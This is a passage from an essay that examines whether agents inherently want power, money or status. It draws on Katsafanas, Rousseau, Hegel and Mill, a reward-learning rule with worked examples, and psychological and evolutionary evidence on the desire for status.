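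Katsafanas has two replies. One is that people seek only the resistance that belongs to the activity, which may be very slight. A man who watches a sitcom on the couch still has to pay attention, hold himself up and resist the temptation to do something else. In a review of *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, Katsafanas's 2013 book-length account of the theory, Silk suggests changing the example. The man is now lying down with his head at the perfect angle, and is content to let his thoughts wander or his eyes close. Even if some resistance remains, it seems wrong to say he is aiming at it.

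The other reply is that a small action can be part of a larger one that does aim at resistance. Moving a pen across a page isn't much of a challenge, but it may be part of writing a difficult paper. Silk answers that this makes the claim too easy to prove. Everyone presumably seeks some challenge in life, and every action is part of a life, so by this reasoning every action, even a nap, would aim at power.

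Huddleston's comparison with energy seems to identify the underlying mistake. Every action uses some energy, but people don't normally act in order to use energy. Similarly, people might overcome something in every action without aiming to. The argument works only if resistance attracts people even when they could easily avoid it, and in the glasses and coffee examples it plainly doesn't.

A more modest claim survives, that people want resistance in many of the things they do. *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (Katsafanas 2013) draws on psychological research about human motivation, including evidence that people get the most satisfaction from challenges that are neither too easy nor beyond them. This may explain some cases that usefulness does not. A man with no projects to pay for may want a second hundred million because he enjoys the struggle to make it and uses the money to measure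 how well he is doing. One could test this by offering him the same sum as a gift. If he would rather earn it, the struggle was at least part of what he wanted. But this is a fact about him, and other rich people might take the gift and stop working.

### Whether the argument covers agents other than humans

Katsafanas states his conclusion for human actions, and the premise that all of them come from drives is a claim about human psychology. To show that power belongs to agency itself, he would need to show that nothing could act without drives. Huddleston thinks that this is very implausible. He proposes a simpler account, on which an action is purposive behaviour that aims at some goal, where the goal guides whatever is acting and it represents the goal to itself on some level. Cats and dogs can act on this account, and clouds can't. (He treats complex computers as a borderline case.)

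For example, a creature might want only to keep a certain valley dry. It builds dams, learns from its failures and plans for the spring floods. It uses easier methods whenever it finds them, and if the river dried up by itself, it would be delighted and do nothing more. The creature meets a great deal of resistance and would prefer to meet none, but there seems to be little reason to deny that it acts.

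In another of Huddleston's examples, some economists spray a potion into the air that makes everyone strive to satisfy as many of their own preferences as possible in everything they do. Huddleston uses the example to ask where reasons come from, but it also bears on contingency. The aim would be universal and inescapable, yet people would have it only because of the spray. Likewise, if natural selection gave all humans drives, a will to power could be inescapable for us and still contingent on evolution.

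### The shmagency objection

A defender could reply that the creature in the valley does not really act, because real action includes the pursuit of resistance. David Enoch objects to this sort of reply in his 2006 paper *Agency, Shmagency*. If we reserve the word "agent" for beings that aim at power, the creature is a "shmagent", which does everything an agent does except seek resistance. Enoch asks why it should care that it isn't an agent.

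*Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism* (Robertson 2017) explains the objection with a game of chess. Ann moves her knight diagonally. Bob tells her that this isn't a legal move, and if she doesn't care about the rules, she isn't playing chess. Ann replies that he can call the game "schmess" if he likes, but this is how she is playing. Bob is right that she isn't playing chess, but he has given her no reason to move her knight differently.

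Katsafanas answers that people can't give up acting the way they can give up chess. Deciding to be a shmagent is itself an action, so anyone who decides this has already aimed at power. Robertson isn't sure this works. A decision may not be an action, and even if it is, its aim may not carry over to what the person does next. People also do many things without deciding to, for instance when they go along with a crowd.

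If Katsafanas is right about how humans are motivated, the reply has some force against a human who tries to opt out. It has no force against the creature in the valley, because that creature never had the aim in the first place.

The reply also has a drawback. To make action inescapable, Katsafanas counts any intentional activity as an action, including an evening on the couch. Robertson asks why anyone should pursue power beyond that minimum. Katsafanas replies that because the aim is present in everything we do, a person who always neglects it is always ignoring reasons he has. But Katsafanas accepts that other reasons can outweigh these, and Silk points out that someone who passes up a challenge for a better reason isn't ignoring any reasons. Silk adds that a person can reasonably want to make money without wanting to make as much as possible.

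So the claim that all agents want power is plausible only if "power" means very little. If holding oneself up on a couch counts as power, perhaps everyone who acts wants it, but that doesn't explain why a dentist who owns her house takes on extra patients. If power means the sort of challenge that a marathon offers, wanting it might help explain why she does, but many agents don't want it.

### Rousseau on self-love

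Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished two kinds of self-love in his *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755). *Amour de soi* is an animal's concern for its own preservation and well-being. *Amour-propre* is a person's concern for how he compares with others and what they think of him. A man with only *amour de soi* wants enough to eat, while a man who also has *amour-propre* minds if his neighbour eats better or thinks him poor.

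Rousseau thought that the first humans lived mostly alone and had no *amour-propre*, because nobody was watching them and it didn't occur to them to compare themselves with others. He suggests it might have begun when families settled near one another and gathered to sing and dance. People started to look at each other and to want others to look at them. Whoever sang best or was the most handsome received the most regard, and public esteem came to have a value.

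In *Emile* (1762), Rousseau explains why the desire is so hard to satisfy. *Amour de soi* is satisfied once our real needs are met, but *amour-propre* makes each of us prefer himself to others and also demand that they prefer him to themselves, which they won't do. This resembles the wish for more than one could ever use, which is hard to explain by usefulness. Rousseau also suggested that the rich value what they have only because others lack it, in which case they would stop enjoying it if everyone were equally rich.

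Frederick Neuhouser argues in *Rousseau's Theodicy of Self-Love* (2008) that *amour-propre*, a concern for what others think of us, need not be a desire to be above them. A person can also satisfy it by being respected as an equal, which everyone could have at once. If he is right, this concern doesn't always lead to competition for rank, and whether it does may depend on upbringing and society.

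On Rousseau's account, an agent need not care about its standing, since his solitary human finds food, avoids danger and makes choices with no thought of anyone's opinion. He admitted that this state of nature may never have existed, and humans have almost certainly always lived in groups. That counts against his account as history, but it doesn't show that such an agent is impossible, and many animals live more or less as he imagined. *Amour-propre*, the concern for one's standing, is therefore contingent for agents on his account, though it may appear wherever people live together and can compare themselves.

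### Hegel on recognition

Hegel's argument in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) begins with a being that has desires and is trying to become certain of its own independence. It first tries to do this by consuming things. Eating an apple shows that the apple was at its disposal, but then the apple is gone and it needs another, so it still depends on objects. An apple also can't acknowledge it as anything, and only another self-conscious being could. Hegel concludes that self-consciousness exists only in being recognised by another.

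In the famous passage that follows, two such beings meet, and each wants recognition without giving any. They fight, and each risks its life to show that it is more than an animal attached to staying alive. If one kills the other, the survivor has nobody left to recognise it. If one gives in, it becomes the bondsman and the other becomes the lord. The recognition the lord receives does not satisfy him, because it comes from someone he regards as a tool. The bondsman, who has feared for his life and now has to work, comes to see himself in the things he makes.

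Hegel concludes that recognition has to be mutual. So even if every self-conscious being needs recognition, commanding others is a poor way to get it. If courtiers praise every poem a king writes because he would otherwise punish them, he can't learn from them whether he is a poet.

Hegel's argument probably doesn't rule out a solitary agent, because it concerns self-consciousness, and many things seem to act without much of that. A dog that digs up a bone is pursuing a goal, whether or not it conceives of itself as a free being.

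The claim could also mean either that we need others to become self-conscious or that we need them to remain so. The first is plausible for humans, because children learn to think about themselves partly from people who talk to them. But a castaway who grew up in a town doesn't lose his self-consciousness when his last companion dies. He still makes plans and blames himself when they fail. A follower of Hegel could reply that he is judging himself by standards he learned from others. That may be true, but it doesn't mean that anybody is recognising him now.

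Robert Pippin's reading of Hegel applies more directly to action, because it makes being an agent partly a social status. On this reading, what a person has done depends partly on how others take it. This is convincing for promises, marriages and votes, which need other people to treat them as such, but less so for digging a well. A man alone on an island who digs down to water has dug a well, even if no one ever finds out.

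An agent indifferent to others' opinion is even easier to imagine, because needing something is different from wanting it. Katsafanas explains that Hegel, in his later *Philosophy of Right*, held that people can fully realise their freedom only within certain institutions, and that laws condemning someone to slavery prevent them from doing so. A free citizen therefore needs courts and officials to treat her as free. But she may never think about this, just as most people need clean air but don't want it until it is missing.

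### What these arguments reach

None of these arguments shows that every agent wants wealth. Money matters in Katsafanas's argument only as something difficult to get, and it hardly matters in Hegel's. The arguments also don't establish a desire for power over others, since people can find resistance in other pursuits and Hegel's lord is worse off than he expected.

Arguments from the nature of agency come closest to succeeding in the case of status. If Hegel is right, self-conscious beings need at least one other to acknowledge them as more than a thing. But this recognition is the standing of an equal, which is only a small part of status. One friend might be enough to provide it, so needing it gives nobody a reason to seek fame. A person who has this recognition could still badly want high public office.

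## How a means comes to be wanted for its own sake

Some people seem to want money for its own sake, which neither usefulness nor the nature of agency explains. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), thought that they learn to. He says money starts out no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and its only worth is in what it will buy. But because people keep using money to get what they want, they come to associate it with satisfaction, and many eventually desire the money itself.

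Mill points out that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires for what money buys fade. An old merchant who no longer travels and has lost his appetite for good food has less use for his profits every year. If he wanted money only as a means, he should want it less, but on Mill's account he may well want it more.

Mill thinks that power and fame, unlike money, each bring some immediate pleasure that at least appears to be natural. A girl who wins a race may enjoy the cheering before she knows what popularity could do for her. Mill still thinks that power and fame attract people mainly because they help so much in getting other things, and that people desire them so intensely because they associate them with everything else they want. So on his account the love of money is entirely learned, but the love of power or fame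 may start as a natural liking that learning strengthens.

### Sidgwick's and Moore's objections

Mill needed this account to defend his ethics. He held that happiness, meaning pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing people desire as an end. People who desire money for itself, or love virtue for itself, seem to be counterexamples. Mill replied that in both cases the thing desired has become part of the person's happiness.

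Henry Sidgwick objected in *The Methods of Ethics* that money can't be a part of happiness in this sense, since it is neither pleasure nor the absence of pain. He thought that Mill had written loosely and meant that money can be a source of pleasure. A miser, for example, enjoys knowing that he has money, without any thought of spending it. G. E. Moore was harsher in "Hedonism", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asked whether Mill believed that the actual coins are in a person's mind, among the pleasant feelings. He accused Mill of breaking down the distinction between means and ends, on which Mill's theory depends, and of confusing what people desire with what is desirable.

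Neither objection does much damage to Mill's psychology. Moore even relies on it, because if people want money for itself, pleasure isn't the only thing they want. Sidgwick's correction is harder to answer, because if the miser wants the pleasure of knowing that he is rich, money is still a means for him, though to a feeling rather than to a purchase. Suppose someone offered to take his gold and make him forget the loss, so that he would go on enjoying the belief that he was rich. If he wanted only the enjoyment, he would have no reason to refuse. But we would expect a miser to refuse, so he seems to want the gold itself.

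Mill would not have accepted this contrast, because he thought that desiring a thing and finding the idea of it pleasant were the same fact. But he distinguished desire from habit. People often keep doing something after they have stopped desiring it, so a retired shopkeeper who picks up every dropped penny may do it from habit and not from love of pennies.

### Functional autonomy and the chimpanzees' poker chips

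The psychologist Gordon Allport gave Mill's idea a modern name in 1937. He called a motive functionally autonomous if it grew out of an earlier motive but no longer depends on it. A man who went to sea to earn a living may long for the sea after retiring on a good pension. His need for wages explains how the longing began but no longer sustains it. Allport's concept describes the old merchant well, but it doesn't explain how a motive becomes independent. The psychologists Stephen Lea and Paul Webley call it underspecified in *Money as tool, money as drug* (2006).

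Behaviourist psychologists proposed that an object can itself come to reward an animal's behaviour if it repeatedly accompanies something the animal already wants, such as food. Psychologists call such an object a conditioned reinforcer, or a token if the animal can pick it up.

At Yale in the 1930s, John Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees to use a slot machine that delivered one grape for each poker chip. According to the magazine Natural History, the animals thought little of the chips at first. Then Moos, a six-year-old male, saw a grape roll out after the experimenter put a chip in the slot. He picked another chip off the floor, pushed it in and waited with his hand in the food cup. Wolfe later made the animals work for chips, and John Cowles ran similar experiments soon afterwards. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) summarize this early work as showing that chimpanzees respond similarly to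 a token and to the food itself.

Wolfe found that chimpanzees preferred poker chips that bought grapes to chips that bought nothing. When one colour bought food and another bought water, hungry animals tended to choose the food chips and thirsty animals the water chips. The chimpanzees had not come to want the chips regardless of their use, but treated them as one would expect them to treat a means.

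Some writers took the experiment to show that chimpanzees use chips as symbols. B. F. Skinner disagreed, and recalls in *Cumulative Record* that he conditioned a rat to behave similarly. He also proposed a reason people want money even when they lack nothing in particular. He argued that because a coin accompanies food, warmth, entertainment and much else, its power to reward would stop depending on a need for any one of them. If he was right, the merchant could still love money after losing his appetite.

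### A learning rule

A simple rule, which computer scientists also use to train machines by reward, makes this kind of learning exact:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,].$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value a learner has come to attach to a situation $s$, such as holding a coin. The reward $r$ is what the learner gets on moving to the next situation, $s'$, and $\gamma$ is again the discount rate for later rewards. The term in brackets is the difference between how things turned out and what the learner expected. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that difference the learner adds to the old estimate.

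Suppose that a coin buys food worth 1, that nothing of value follows the meal, and that $\alpha$ is 0.5. Coins start with a value of 0. After one purchase, a coin's value is $0 + 0.5(1 - 0) = 0.5$. After a second it is $0.5 + 0.5(1 - 0.5) = 0.75$, and after a third it is 0.875. If the shop then closes for good, $r$ falls to 0 and each failed attempt to spend a coin halves its value, to about 0.44, then 0.22, and so on towards 0. Psychologists call this decline extinction.

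The rule also passes value back from the coin to whatever earns it. In the table, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and a worker does a job, receives a coin and tries to spend it. The shop closes after the third round.

| Round | Does the coin buy food? | Value of the job | Value of the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | No | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 5 | No | 0.51 | 0.22 |
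| 6 | No | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The job becomes more attractive in round 4, because the worker does it before finding out that the shop has closed. For some time after that, the job has a higher value than the coin it pays. Both values eventually fall to zero, but someone who watched the worker only in rounds 4 and 5 might think that he had come to love work or wages for their own sake.

If having a coin were a final goal, the coin would bring some reward, say 0.3, whether or not it bought anything. Its value would approach 1.3 while the shop was open. After the shop closed, it would fall to 0.8, 0.55 and 0.43, and settle at 0.3. Extinction therefore tests whether money has become a final goal. Once people have tried often enough to spend money and failed, their desire for it should disappear if they want it only because of what it has brought them, but some should remain if they want it for itself.

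The rule doesn't change $r$, however. It can make a person very eager for coins, but it can't turn them into a final goal. For Mill to be right, possession itself has to become rewarding, which requires some further process.

People can also stop wanting a means without repeated disappointment. Someone who understands what coins are for can lose interest in them as soon as he hears that the shop has closed, before any purchase fails. So a sudden loss of interest suggests that the person had been reasoning about means and ends, while a slow one suggests that he had learned by repetition.

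One complication with the test is that the rule changes the value of a coin only when the learner tries to spend it, so a hoarder who never goes to the shop never finds out that it has closed. Simon Kemp and Randolph Grace, in a commentary on Lea and Webley's paper, describe a similar effect in dogs that had learned to jump a hurdle to avoid an electric shock and kept jumping long after the experimenters had switched the shocks off. Kemp and Grace suggest that some people who work too much may be like this. A man who saves because he is afraid of being poor never becomes poor, so he never learns whether he needed to save. His desire for money could last all his life and still be only a desire for safety. Habit is another complication, as Mill saw. Someone may go on collecting worthless coins out of habit, so collecting them shows that he still wants them only if he is willing to give up something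 else he likes to get them.

### Money as a tool and as a drug

Lea and Webley point out that money is only about 3,000 years old, too short a time for natural selection to have produced an instinct for it, and that no other animal has anything obviously similar. They compare two explanations of why people want it so much. On the tool theory, people want money only for what they can exchange it for. On the drug theory, money also works somewhat like saccharin, which satisfies our liking for sweet things without the nourishment that made the liking useful to our ancestors. Lea and Webley think that humans have instincts to trade and to play with small objects, and that money can partly satisfy these instincts even when it brings no real benefit. In terms of the learning rule, money would then have some reward of its own.

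"Money as Tool, Money as Drug" doesn't reject the theory that people want money as a tool for getting other things, but it argues that the theory leaves too much unexplained. Much of its evidence concerns odd behaviour towards money. Children tend to overestimate the size of coins. After Britain's currency went decimal, adults remembered the old coins as larger than their new equivalents, which were the same size. When a coin replaced the British pound note in 1983, the press was furious, and people spent the coins faster than the notes. Many people judge prices and wages by the number of pounds or dollars rather than by what the money will buy. Young adults in Britain also felt that money was an unsuitable present for their mothers, although a mother could use it to buy exactly what she wanted.

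These findings show that people don't treat money only as a neutral tool, but few of them bear on whether anyone wants it for its own sake. Someone can misremember the size of a coin without especially wanting to own it. People who ignore inflation may find the arithmetic difficult. A son who won't give his mother cash probably thinks it would look like a payment, which reflects his view of presents rather than how much he wants money.

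Brain imaging seems more relevant. Lea and Webley cite a 2004 experiment by Samuel McClure and colleagues in which the prospect of immediate money activated brain areas associated with immediate reward. The payment came as tokens for an online bookshop, so participants would have to wait days for anything they bought. Lea and Webley argue that on the tool theory the response should have resembled the response to a delayed reward. But the learning rule also predicts an early response, because the token acquires value from what usually follows it. In another commentary, Sanjay Chandrasekharan describes research in which dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, responded at first to a reward and, after training, to a cue that predicted it. The bookshop result therefore doesn't show that the tokens had become a final goal.

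An experiment with smokers is harder to explain with the tool theory. At the end of a long lecture, Arthur Markman and colleagues approached German students who were smokers. They let some smoke and kept the others in the room, and gave everyone coffee, which increases the craving. Each student could then buy raffle tickets for 25 pfennigs. The prize, drawn a week later, was three cartons of cigarettes for some students and about the same value in cash for others. Students who had smoked bought cash tickets fairly often, but those who craved a cigarette rarely did. The cash would have bought cigarettes, so on the tool theory the craving should not have made it less attractive. The result also counts against Skinner's view that the appeal of money doesn't depend on what a person currently lacks.

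### Objections to the drug theory

Paul Romanowich, Edmund Fantino and Stephanie Stolarz-Fantino think conditioned reinforcement and extinction are enough to support the tool theory. Money is a powerful reward because it accompanies so many good things and can also buy them later, when a person may want them more. Once it stops doing so, they argue, its influence usually fades quickly. They include a photograph of a woman using a pile of banknotes as kindling during the German inflation of 1923.

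Lea and Webley reply that there is little evidence for Skinner's account of money. In nearly all the animal experiments, each token bought only one kind of reward, and its appeal varied with how much the animal wanted that reward. Experimenters have found it very difficult to link a token to more than one kind of reward. Token systems often work well with people, but the people in those studies already understood money, so the results can't show how anyone first came to want it.

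This is a good reply to Skinner, but it doesn't answer the point about extinction. Lea and Webley accept that people drop a failing currency very quickly. They stress that these people still want dollars, but the tool theory predicts this too, since dollars still buy things. Their better evidence is that some people keep a few old or foreign coins that they can't spend. This may be a small final desire, or it may be sentiment about a holiday or a grandfather. Either way, hardly anyone would work extra hours to get more of these coins.

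George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, agrees that people get an emotional reward from money beyond what they can buy with it, but he doesn't think special instincts are needed to explain this. He asks why an instinct for play or trade would make coins look larger. He thinks people can't enjoy a pleasant emotion at will for long, because it soon goes stale. They need occasions for it that are rare and outside their control, such as a win by their team. Money is an excellent occasion because it is hard to get and everyone has a use for it. Some of his acquaintances admit that they are tempted to drive further for cheap petrol than the saving could justify, because they enjoy finding it. They wouldn't do this if it didn't seem to save them money. So the pleasure depends on money being useful, even though it isn't a desire for what the money buys. Ainslie therefore expects the pleasure to fade, after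 a delay, when a currency becomes worthless.

Lea and Webley answer that the drug theory becomes dangerously vague unless it specifies which instincts money satisfies. They add that money may not be special enough to make a very good prize. But Ainslie's account seems to fit the collapse of currencies better than theirs does. If their account is right, playing with small objects should be as much fun after an inflation as before it, but people in 1923 did not keep collecting banknotes as toys.

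Kevin Kniffin, an anthropologist, proposes that status is the underlying motive. He cites the economist Robert Frank, who found that where people work closely together, the best performers often earn less than standard economic theory predicts and the worst earn more. Frank concluded that the best accept lower pay in return for higher rank among their colleagues. Kniffin also mentions athletes who earn millions and still argue that they are underpaid. He thinks they treat salary as a measure of their status.

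Lea and Webley answer that money is connected directly with trade but only indirectly with status. They also count pursuing money for status as using it as a tool. That seems right, and it makes Kniffin's examples less of a problem for the tool theory than for the view that the athletes love money. One could test whether an athlete cares only about his standing by offering him a large pay rise that nobody else would ever learn of. If he cared only about that, he would have little reason to want the rise.

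### Misers, hoarders and the brain

True misers would be the best evidence that money can become a final goal. The philosophers Don Ross and David Spurrett object that people who hoard money just to have it, not for security or status, are extremely rare, and that Lea and Webley cite no figures on how common they are. Lea and Webley agree in their reply that misers are unusual. Later research on hoarding has done little to show how common misers are. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association made hoarding disorder a separate diagnosis, but it applies to people who find it very hard to part with possessions, whatever these are worth. They typically fill their homes with newspapers, clothes, containers and the like, so the condition is only loosely related to the love of money.

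In the laboratory study *Overearning* (2013), Christopher Hsee and colleagues let ordinary people either relax to music or earn chocolates by listening to an unpleasant noise. Participants could eat the chocolates in the next part of the session but could not take any home. Those who could earn quickly earned more than they ate. Hsee and colleagues concluded that people tend to go on earning until they are tired rather than until they have enough. The extra chocolates were useless to the participants, but earning them doesn't require a love of chocolates as possessions. The participants apparently didn't consider how many they could use, which is closer to Mill's idea of habit.

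A strong desire for something does not show that it is wanted for its own sake. Lea and Webley describe an experiment from 1953 in which patients hung from a bar for as long as they could. They managed about 45 seconds at first, about 75 with strong urging or hypnosis, and about 110 when the experimenter held out a five-dollar bill. The patients plainly wanted the money, but they could all have wanted it only for what it would buy.

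Brain imaging has the same limitation. In his commentary, Harold Mouras reports that the prospect of winning money activates some of the same areas as cocaine does in addicts. A 2013 review by Guillaume Sescousse and colleagues combined many imaging studies and found that money, food and erotic pictures activate a largely shared set of regions. So people don't respond to money with calculation alone. But these regions would respond to money whether it was rewarding in itself or only through its link to other rewards. To tell the difference, researchers would have to scan people before and after their money became useless.

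As Mill thought, people clearly learn to be drawn to things that have brought them what they wanted, and so do chimpanzees. The evidence is much weaker for his other claim, that the attraction often survives once those things stop being useful. The love of money depends on a society that uses money, and it may also depend on how an agent learns, because a being that worked out the use of each coin afresh would have no reason to become attached to coins.

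Respect and power are harder to test in this way. When a currency collapses, we can see what people do with the notes, but no known society has made it useless to be well thought of. Children also get food, comfort and praise from the same few people, so before they can talk they could come to associate approval with nearly everything else they want. A retired minister who still hopes strangers will recognise him in the street may have learned to want this during his career, or he may always have enjoyed attention, even before it was useful to him, as Mill's exception allows.

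## Whether natural selection built in a desire for status

If people enjoy attention before they learn what it can get them, the likeliest reason is natural selection. The argument that selection gave humans a desire for status goes roughly as follows:

1. Where people compete for food, allies and mates, those with higher rank tend to get more of them.
2. People who get more of them leave more surviving children on average.
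3. People differ in how much they want rank, and children partly inherit the difference.
4. People who want rank more are more likely to get it.
5. Over many generations, the desire for rank therefore becomes more common.

This would be a final desire, because nobody has to know that rank leads to children.

The advantage can be very small. Suppose that one inherited variant makes people want rank, that children copy it from one parent, and that carriers leave 1 per cent more surviving children than everyone else. If $p$ is the share of carriers in one generation and $p'$ their share in the next, then

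$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = 1.01 \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The variant would take about 920 generations to go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent. At 25 years per generation, that is about 23,000 years, a small part of the time humans have existed. Desires depend on many genes and on upbringing, so the real process would be much messier.

Most research on the argument is about whether higher rank leads people to have more children. There is much less on whether wanting rank helps people gain it, or on how far children inherit the desire.

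### Dominance and prestige

Dominance, or rank gained by force or threat, is easy to explain. A baboon that has lost two fights with a stronger one does better to give way than to risk getting hurt again. Prestige, or rank that others grant freely, is harder to explain, since it isn't obvious why anyone would defer to a person who is no threat to them.

The anthropologists Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, explain prestige as deference that people give in exchange for the chance to learn. On their account, natural selection favoured people who could tell which of their neighbours were most successful and copy them. But many skills are hard to copy from a distance. A young man who wants to make good poisoned arrows may have to spend months with the best arrow-maker in the camp. To win the older man's favour, he carries his things, praises him and gives him good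 cuts of meat. A newcomer who can't judge arrows can still see whom the others listen to and start by learning from that person.

On this account, people should avoid a dominant man and look away from him, but seek out a prestigious one and watch him closely. They may also copy habits of his that have nothing to do with his success, because they often can't tell which habits matter.

The theory directly explains why people defer to others, but not why they want deference themselves. If deference brings meat and help, selection could favour people who enjoy it and work to earn it. But an equally skilled arrow-maker who cared only about arrows would receive the same deference, so the desire for it spreads only if it makes people more skilled or more generous.

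Researchers have compared dominance and prestige among the Tsimane, who hunt, fish and grow crops in the Bolivian Amazon. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, an overview of this work, dominant men, who could win a fight, and prestigious men, who were respected for their expertise or character, had more children within marriage than other men their age. Fewer of the prestigious men's children died. Both kinds of men had more affairs and more support from allies, but they did not receive more food from others than their peers did, although this is a usual benefit of status. Status seemed to lead to more children most strongly through marriage, since prestigious men married women who began having children younger.

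### Status and children in 33 societies

Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, combined 288 results from 46 studies. They compared four signs of a man's status (physical strength or size, hunting skill, wealth and political influence) with measures of reproductive success such as births, surviving children and number of wives. The overall correlation was 0.19, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 0.31, which means that status accounts for only about 4 per cent of the differences between men in reproductive success. But if the desire for status is partly heritable and helps men gain status, even a weak link could have made that desire more common over hundreds of generations.

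Their main question was whether status mattered less among foragers, who live on wild plants and animals. Many foraging groups are fairly egalitarian and act together against anyone who tries to dominate them. If high status began to lead to more children only with farming, about 10,000 years ago, selection has had only about 400 generations to act. At the 1 per cent advantage in the example above, the variant would have spread from 1 per cent of people to about 35 per cent in that time.

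Von Rueden and Jaeggi found no significant difference:

| How people live | Number of results | Link between men's status and reproductive success |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 64 | 0.18 |
| Gardening with simple tools | 108 | 0.17 |
| Farming with ploughs or draught animals | 101 | 0.18 |
| Herding | 15 | 0.29 |

The figure for herders is the least certain because it comes from few results. The interval for foragers is also wide, from 0.05 to 0.32, so the true link could be much weaker or stronger than the link among farmers. However, *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* reports a similar result. Across 90 human populations, inequality in the number of children hardly varied with how people got their food.

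The link between status and surviving children varied more with marriage customs than with farming. It was about 0.30 in societies where some men have several wives and 0.19 in monogamous ones. Among other primates, the link between a male's rank and his mating success was far stronger, at 0.80 on the transformed scale that von Rueden and Jaeggi used, or about 0.66 as an ordinary correlation. The two researchers suggest that humans differ because people depend on one another for food and can band together against bullies, and because women have more choice of partner.

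### Why this does not settle the matter

A correlation between status and number of children can arise in several ways. A man with six grown sons has six allies, so his children may have given him his influence. Good health could also give a man both a large family and a reputation as a hunter.

A more serious problem is that none of the 288 results measured how much anyone wanted status. Suppose the desire for status has a correlation of 0.3 with having it, and affects how many children a man has only through his status. The correlation between the desire and the number of children would then be only 0.3 × 0.19, or about 0.06. Selection could still act on a correlation that small, but the 0.3 is invented. If strength and talent determine who gains status, selection may have favoured those traits without favouring ambition. The study also covers only men, so it can't explain why women want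 respect.

Even if wanting status led people to have more children, each generation could still learn the desire by experiencing the benefits of respect. To distinguish an evolved desire from a learned one, we need signs of the desire that learning can't easily explain.

Jessica Tracy and David Matsumoto (2008) compared photographs of sighted and blind judo athletes at the 2004 Olympic and Paralympic Games. Winners tended to raise their arms, tilt back their heads and expand their chests, including athletes blind from birth, who could never have seen anyone else do it. People in very different places, including villages in Fiji, seem to read this pose as a sign of high status. Humans probably wouldn't have an inborn way of displaying success unless it had long mattered what others thought of them. But an inborn reaction to winning is not enough to show that people are born wanting to outrank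 others.

### Rich countries today

*A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* notes that contraception has weakened the link between sex and having children. Researchers studying industrial societies therefore often count a man's sexual partners instead of his children, assuming that more partners would once have meant more children.

Higher-status people still tend to have more children, at least among men. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite several studies in which richer men had modestly more children, largely because poorer men were more likely to have none. The demographer Martin Kolk later used Swedish registers to add up the lifetime earnings of people born between 1940 and 1970. Men who earned more had more children in every cohort. Women who earned more had fewer children in the older cohorts but more in the younger ones. *A matter of time*, a study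 of the whole population of Finland, also treats social status as a factor in both partner choice and childbearing.

These studies mostly measure income or social class rather than respect, and they provide little evidence about where the desire for status came from. A few generations of richer men having slightly larger families could not have created it. If the link between wealth and family size disappeared, people could still want status because the desire helped their ancestors reproduce, just as they still like sugar because that taste helped their ancestors survive.

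### The psychological evidence

Anderson and colleagues tested the desire for status against four criteria and concluded that it is fundamental. If the desire is fundamental, having or lacking status should affect people's long-term well-being and health. The desire should also drive many kinds of behaviour, not derive from some other motive, and appear in all sorts of people.

Substantial evidence links status to well-being. In several kinds of groups, people whom their peers respected more were happier, with an average standardised coefficient of 0.45. Business students became happier if their standing rose when they left university for a job, and less happy if it fell. In one experiment, researchers exposed 106 volunteers to a cold virus and quarantined them for five days. Those with lower standing in their communities were more likely to develop an infection.

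Many of the health studies, however, ask people to place themselves on a drawing of a ladder that represents their community. A depressed person may choose a low rung because he is depressed. Anderson and colleagues reply that people judge their own standing accurately, but the correlation they cite between self-ratings and other people's ratings is only about 0.5, so depression could still influence the self-ratings. Low standing could also harm people who had no desire for rank, because others treat them badly.

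Anderson and colleagues describe a company whose vice presidents all had a desk set with one pen. One of them moved to a set with two pens, and within four days all of them had sets with three. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a pay rise for a grander job title. A review of 208 stress experiments found that the hormone cortisol rose more than three times as much when others might judge a person's performance as when nobody would. People evidently care a great deal about how they look to others. But a grand title may also help someone get the next job, so giving up money for it doesn't prove that the title is a final goal.

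The case is weakest on the criterion about other motives. Anderson and colleagues mainly consider one rival explanation, that people seek status in order to be liked and accepted, and they answer it well. Status still predicted happiness, self-esteem and depression when researchers controlled for acceptance, and people often protect their status in ways that don't make them more likeable, such as refusing to ask for help. But this evidence doesn't rule out a learned desire for status, which would produce the same results.

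Anderson and colleagues' best evidence that the desire for status is universal is a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, in which those who felt respected were happier in every region. But the survey asked people whether others treated them with respect and whether they felt proud of something, and a person can answer yes to both without outranking anybody. Anderson and colleagues admit that research across cultures is scant. They also note that their conclusion is puzzling, because psychologists usually find that some people seek power while others actively avoid it. If selection built in a general desire for rank, it is odd that the desire for respect is so much more widespread than the desire for control.

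### Wanting more respect than others have

Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, tested whether people want respect between equals or rank above others. They put students into groups of five and had them rate one another's status from false summaries of personality tests. They then told each student that the group had rated him or her either 4 or 6 out of 7, and had rated the others either 4 or 6 on average. The analysis covered 226 students.

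Students felt better when their own rating was high, and also when the others' ratings were low. Those with a 6 reported higher well-being if the others had 4s than if everyone had a 6, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). When everyone had the same rating, well-being was almost the same whether that rating was high or low. Anderson and Hildreth conclude that the desire for status is competitive.

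The design weakens this conclusion. The students believed that the ratings would help decide who led a later exercise. A student rated 6 in a group of 4s could expect to lead, while in a group with equal ratings nobody had an advantage, however high the ratings were. The number also meant little except by comparison, because the students had not worked together. By contrast, a doctor whose colleagues bring her their hardest cases can tell that they respect her without knowing how much they respect one another.

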